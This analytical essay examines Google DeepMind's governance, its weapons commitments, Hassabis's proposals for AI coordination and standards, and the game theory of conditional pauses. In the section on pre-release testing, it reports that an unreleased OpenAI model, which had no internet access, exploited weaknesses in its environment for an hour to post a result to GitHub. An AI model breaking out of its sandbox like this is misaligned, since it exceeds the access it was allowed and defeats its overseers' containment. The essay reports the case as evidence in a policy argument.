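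The founders hoped to raise $5 billion for this company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's first backers, pledged $1 billion. DeepMind lost about $660 million in 2019. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about 18 months and the full $5 billion between seven and eight years, even if computing costs had stopped growing. The other $4 billion would have been hard to raise because a company without shares can't offer investors part of its profits. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had the same difficulty and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to bring in investors.

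The third plan was to spin out DeepMind's research into a separate company, which would receive $15 billion from Google over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss. Google could no longer have given the researchers orders, but it would have remained their main source of money and could have refused to renew the deal. A ten-year agreement signed in 2018 or 2019 would have expired in 2028 or 2029, around Legg's forecast date for AGI. The founders might therefore have been asking Google for more money just when they most needed to be able to refuse its requests.

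Google rejected the idea of independence for DeepMind. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. The Verge covered her story in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had suggested a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the other options. DeepMind's spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures", and said it still had "operational autonomy".

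Olson's anonymous sources therefore support the outline of Mallaby's story, though not his figures. The sources also support the founders' account of why they wanted independence. Anyone who thinks a single project should build AGI without close rivals has a strong reason to care who controls that project. But Google was pressing DeepMind to turn its research into products at the time, so the founders would also have had ordinary reasons to want independence.

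After the talks ended, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives.

### What happened to panels of outsiders

DeepMind and Google each appointed independent people during these years. When DeepMind launched its health business in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine to review the business. The members included Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, according to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, July 2017).

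DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015, before the panel existed. In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Unlike the Commissioner, a regulator with legal powers, the panel could only advise and publish. In late 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the health team, and the panel ended. According to 9to5Google, the move raised fears about patients' privacy, which an independent panel could have examined.

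In March 2019 Google made its own attempt at independent oversight, naming eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it.

The health panel reviewed its subject until a reorganisation took away what it was reviewing. The advisory council collapsed before it had done any work. The company could shut down either body at will, even though both were meant to oversee it. The 3-3-3 board might have had the same weakness, depending on how the lawyers drafted it.

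### Hassabis's case for influence

Hassabis drew the broader lesson that "safety isn't about governance structures," according to Mallaby's account, which the magazine Colossus excerpted as *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist*. He now believes he can do more for safety by having influence inside Google than by fighting it for a formal check on its power.

OpenAI's history gives him some support. Its nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff sided with Altman and threatened to leave, and the company couldn't function without them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A respected insider who persuades colleagues early may well achieve more than a board that steps in at the end.

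Outsiders can't check personal influence. They can't tell whether Hassabis privately talked Google out of something dangerous, tried and failed, or never tried. A secret ethics board is hardly easier to check. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left the lab in 2026, calls relying on personal influence "building a world-reshaping technology on personal trust" in a heading of his resignation essay.

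Hassabis's influence also depends on his position, which has changed. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab in his place, reports directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had been handing over his duties for at least a year. As Alphabet's chief scientist he may still be able to influence Pichai, but he chose to give up direct control of the lab. A board seat with defined powers would at least have passed to a successor, whereas the lab's staff now have to rely on Kavukcuoglu's judgment, about which the public knows much less.

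### The promise about weapons

Outsiders have been able to track only one term of the sale, the promise about military use, because large defence contracts tend to become public. Google and the founders later replaced that promise with narrower ones, and Google then dropped the most important restriction.

In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The company then published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The principles still allowed a lot of military work that the 2014 promise had forbidden. That year DeepMind and its three founders also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision.

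On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Transformer reports that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Two months later Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted, and that openly available models had already given everyone access to much of the technology. He called it a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought his lab was the best in the world.

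"Nothing's changed about our principles," he added, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. In that sense he may be right. But such a test allows anything the person applying it believes is worthwhile, while a ban, which the founders had asked for in 2014, is meant to hold even when that person is under pressure to say yes.

Staff opposition grew after the change. The Financial Times reported that about 300 of the lab's London employees were trying to unionise by April 2025, partly because of Google's defence work. A year later Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work. The terms allow "any lawful government purpose" and contain no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal*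 (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-written summary. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to stop the contract or at least attach conditions to it. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms, and he says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, nobody took it further, and Google signed a contract with weaker restrictions than OpenAI's after senior managers had assured him that it wouldn't sign.

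Turner has a grievance, Google might have had good reasons for setting his proposal aside, and the Pentagon might have refused his terms. Still, the episode is a fair test of Hassabis's view, because the proposal reached him and his influence was supposed to make formal checks unnecessary. Hassabis may have argued for limits and lost, or he may have thought the deal was acceptable, which would fit what he told Perrigo. An outsider can't tell which, though only the first would mean that his influence had failed. Turner points out that Anthropic kept its limits under pressure from the Pentagon, so a frontier lab could refuse. But unlike DeepMind, Anthropic has no parent company to overrule it.

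*Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also resigned in June. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC spoke that month to several more staff who had left or were leaving over military use, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2018 pledge, announced his departure in August, but Turner says that no public information connects it to the contract.

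On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes the company as saying it has "acted in good faith from the outset". If the unions win, they will have a legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers Google accepts. Even so, they will be the first bodies in the lab's history with powers that Google can't withdraw by itself.

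### The councils inside Google DeepMind

The lab's current safety bodies are all internal. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with the Responsibility and Safety Council. The second council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles in February 2025, so the reviewers have fewer rules to check projects against.

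The 2025 version of the lab's Frontier Safety Framework gives both councils a formal role in decisions about dangerous capabilities. When a model comes close to a dangerous level of some ability, this triggers a response plan, which the councils are among the bodies that can review and approve. Legg therefore has a more direct role in safety than any outside panel had at DeepMind. But his council has no independent voting members, and if Pichai disagreed with its advice, it could not appeal to anyone outside Google.

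## Hassabis's calls for international coordination while competing

Hassabis gave up on getting a formal check on his lab from Google, but he has kept asking for one that would cover every lab. Since 2023, while running one of the labs his proposals were meant to restrain, he has called for an international laboratory, an international inspectorate, a pause that everyone joins and, in July 2026, an American standards body.

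The laboratory would resemble CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which about two dozen countries pay for and govern together. Hassabis wants leading researchers from around the world to take the last steps to AGI there, as rigorously as they can. Member governments would presumably decide what the laboratory did, though he hasn't explained how they would settle disputes. The arrangement would bind only those who joined. CERN has no commercial rivals because no company can make money from a particle collider. An AGI laboratory would have several, and governments would have to buy them out, shut them down or persuade them to give up their best people.

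The inspectorate would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that he would like to see an AI equivalent "one day". By 2025 he was describing the inspectorate as a counterpart to the laboratory that would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The nuclear agency's rules bind countries that have signed agreements with it, and evidence of a breach triggers action. But the agency can't punish anyone itself, so it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI labs, could each veto a penalty.

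At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he said. He added that it would do little good for one company, or even the whole West, to stop unless the rest of the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. A conditional pause like this binds nobody, and each developer decides for itself whether to stop once everyone else has agreed to. If every developer waits for the others to agree first, they could all sincerely want to pause and never do so.

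### The Standards Body

Hassabis has worked out only the standards body in any detail. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that licenses brokers and writes and enforces rules for Wall Street. Members' fees fund FINRA, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

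The Standards Body would first choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of which country it came from or whether the public could download it. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Labs would share each frontier model with the Body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure its abilities in areas such as hacking and biological threats, look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails, and check that people could read its reasoning. The labs would help write the first tests. Later the Body would write its own and keep them secret, so labs couldn't tune their models to pass. Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had been shown to work. After that, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the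 United States.

The Body's board would decide. In the essay, Hassabis asks only that the board include independent experts and people from the open-source community. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that he wants a majority of independents, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The rules would apply at first to companies that volunteered, then to any company that wanted American customers. Failing a test would lead to exclusion from the market.

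Hassabis is much vaguer about slowing down. He mentions it in a single clause of the essay, where he writes that the Body's work could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, on what evidence, or what would happen to a lab that refused. Exclusion from the market is a poor threat here, because a lab can keep developing a model without selling it.

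Testing before release has a similar gap. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had instructions to post a result on GitHub but was running in an environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment until it could post the result. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this.

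The 30-day period wasn't new either. In June President Trump had signed an order asking companies for early access to their models, after cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Hassabis added an independent board and a route from voluntary to compulsory testing.

### Support, criticism and a body without a government

Rivals liked the plan. Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Suleyman, who now runs the company's AI division, both endorsed it. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct federal control, Kahn reports. Amodei wanted a stronger measure, a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*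 (2026).

Critics focused on FINRA's own record. Kahn cites the consulting firm SLCG, which found that in FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, though at least 13 seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety nonprofit, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to making it mandatory, with independent audits. Hassabis had set a condition for that change, that the tests be "effective and robust", but he gave no date and didn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met.

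The plan would also start in the United States and become international later. In her blog post *AI*, Barbara Kellerman infers that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. Mallaby told Chatham House in *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that he thinks Europe will have to follow the American lead. American leadership could work for commercial models. Kahn compares it with medicines, where many countries rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government that built a dangerous model for its own army wouldn't care about American customers, and neither would a Chinese company content to sell elsewhere. Hassabis had said at Davos that a Western pause would be of little use by itself, and by that standard the Body could only be a first step.

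The American part soon ran into trouble. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing their own body.

On 12 September Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports. Three days after Amodei's call, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards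 body* (2026).

The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and decide who was qualified to audit a lab, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to run it without government oversight. Hassabis's version had a federal overseer and was meant to acquire legal force. Without those, a lab that dislikes a ruling can ignore it or leave. A private group would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less.

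In late September the Authority was still a plan, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hassabis had told Axios he wanted his proposed body working "before year-end". It is unclear whether the Authority had opened by early December.

On 29 September, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies also signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. At Alphabet, that would make directors responsible for a formal check on frontier AI. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"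 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### Competing in the meantime

Google reacted to ChatGPT's success in late 2022 with an internal "code red", and Hassabis described the contest as "wartime". In April 2023, Pichai announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain. This left one fewer lab in the race, but Google merged them to move faster. Pichai said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

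The new lab released its first Gemini models that December and has brought out new generations since. Gemini 3, in November 2025, was good enough that Altman declared his own "code red" at OpenAI. This is some evidence against the founders' claim that their entry wouldn't much worsen the race, since a strong Gemini made OpenAI hurry just as ChatGPT had made Google hurry.

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis wrote that the field wasn't giving itself "the time and space" to get the next step right. A week later, Google launched three more Gemini models, all smaller than its flagship. His proposal would not have stopped their release, but his lab did not take the extra time he was asking for.

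The clearest dispute over Google DeepMind's conduct concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they tested frontier models for severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April. Google defended this by saying that the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model beforehand. But within days anyone could use the model for free, so the label made little difference to the risk. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the lab of breaking its promise. Hassabis now lists publishing model cards among the practices that frontier labs should adopt.

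In one respect, the lab's Frontier Safety Framework is stricter than the Standards Body would be. The September 2025 version requires staff to make a documented case that the risks are acceptable before some large internal uses of a model as well as before its release, which covers part of the period that a pre-release test misses. But in the February 2025 version, the lab wrote that some protections do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

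Outside graders put Google DeepMind slightly behind its main American rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the labs' safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Google DeepMind a C, up from a C− that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, and Musk's xAI got a D. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling systems smarter than people.

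### When a conditional pause works

Whether promises to pause are enough depends on what each lab would do if it knew the others had stopped. Suppose two labs, A and B, each score the possible outcomes from 0 to 5 by their own preferences. The tables list A's score first.

In the first case, each lab likes a joint pause best:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

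If A knows that B will pause, A does better by pausing (4 against 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 against 0). So two labs that both want a pause can still end up racing because they mistrust each other. If q is the chance A gives to B pausing, then pausing is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which equals q + 2. Pausing is better when q is above two thirds. Inspectors who can confirm that B has stopped will push q above that level without the need for threats.

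The second case changes one number. Racing alone is now worth 5 instead of 3:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and finish with 2 points each, although both would have preferred the joint pause. Inspection alone doesn't help, because if A learns that B has stopped, that is the best time for A to race. The labs need a penalty for racing. A penalty of more than 1 point sustains a joint pause once each lab is sure the other will pause. With a penalty of more than 2, pausing is best even for a lab that expects the other to cheat. Fast detection can partly replace the penalty, since B can restart as soon as it catches A, but not if a few weeks' head start would decide the race.

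Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the labs were in a prisoners' dilemma, which the second table shows, but his answer at Davos fits the first table. He may believe that he would honour a joint pause and his rivals wouldn't. Even then, a pause without enforcement would fail, because one lab that prefers to race while the others pause is enough to start everyone racing.

The founders' argument makes this worse. A lab that trusts itself to be much more careful than its rivals has a good reason to want to keep building AGI alone, since it would think it safest for everyone else to stop. It would have little reason to want this if it thought AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The more firmly a lab's leaders believe they are more careful than their rivals, the more likely they are to have the preferences in the second table.

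The preferences of other Google leaders also matter. Hassabis's answer to Chang does not commit Pichai or Kavukcuoglu. Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of Gemini.

### What the labs have given up

A promise to pause if everyone else does commits a lab to nothing until everyone else agrees. Outsiders also learn little from it about what the lab intends, a problem the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In both tables, a lab that intends to race still gains if its rival pauses (3 or 5 points instead of 2), so it too has a reason to promise a pause. Outsiders would learn more from detailed terms, such as which labs have to stop, for how long, and what inspections Google would accept, but Hassabis hasn't published any for a pause. The Standards Body is a more serious offer because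 it would have subjected Google's own models to tests, and he spent months lobbying for it.

The usual reply, which has some merit, is that a lab that pauses alone hands the lead to someone less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is a tiny direct benefit for a real commercial cost, but the delay also gives other labs some evidence that Anthropic would keep to a joint pause, which they would need in the first table.

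The reply works less well for Google DeepMind than for Anthropic, because only a leading lab can hand its lead to a competitor. For much of 2026 the top models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that is behind loses customers and some influence over what happens next if it pauses, but the same labs stay ahead.

Companies can also make some sacrifices without slowing down. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

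A comparable step by Google DeepMind is harder to find. Google held back its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer of 2026, but Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the reason was weak coding performance. In July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners, giving up some sales for the sake of safety. In May it agreed to let the US Commerce Department test its models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share theirs in 2024.

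The independent auditor that Pichai promised in September could become the most substantial step, if Google gives it the kind of access METR has at Anthropic and lets it publish its findings. Google could do that without waiting for anyone else or stopping the training of any model.
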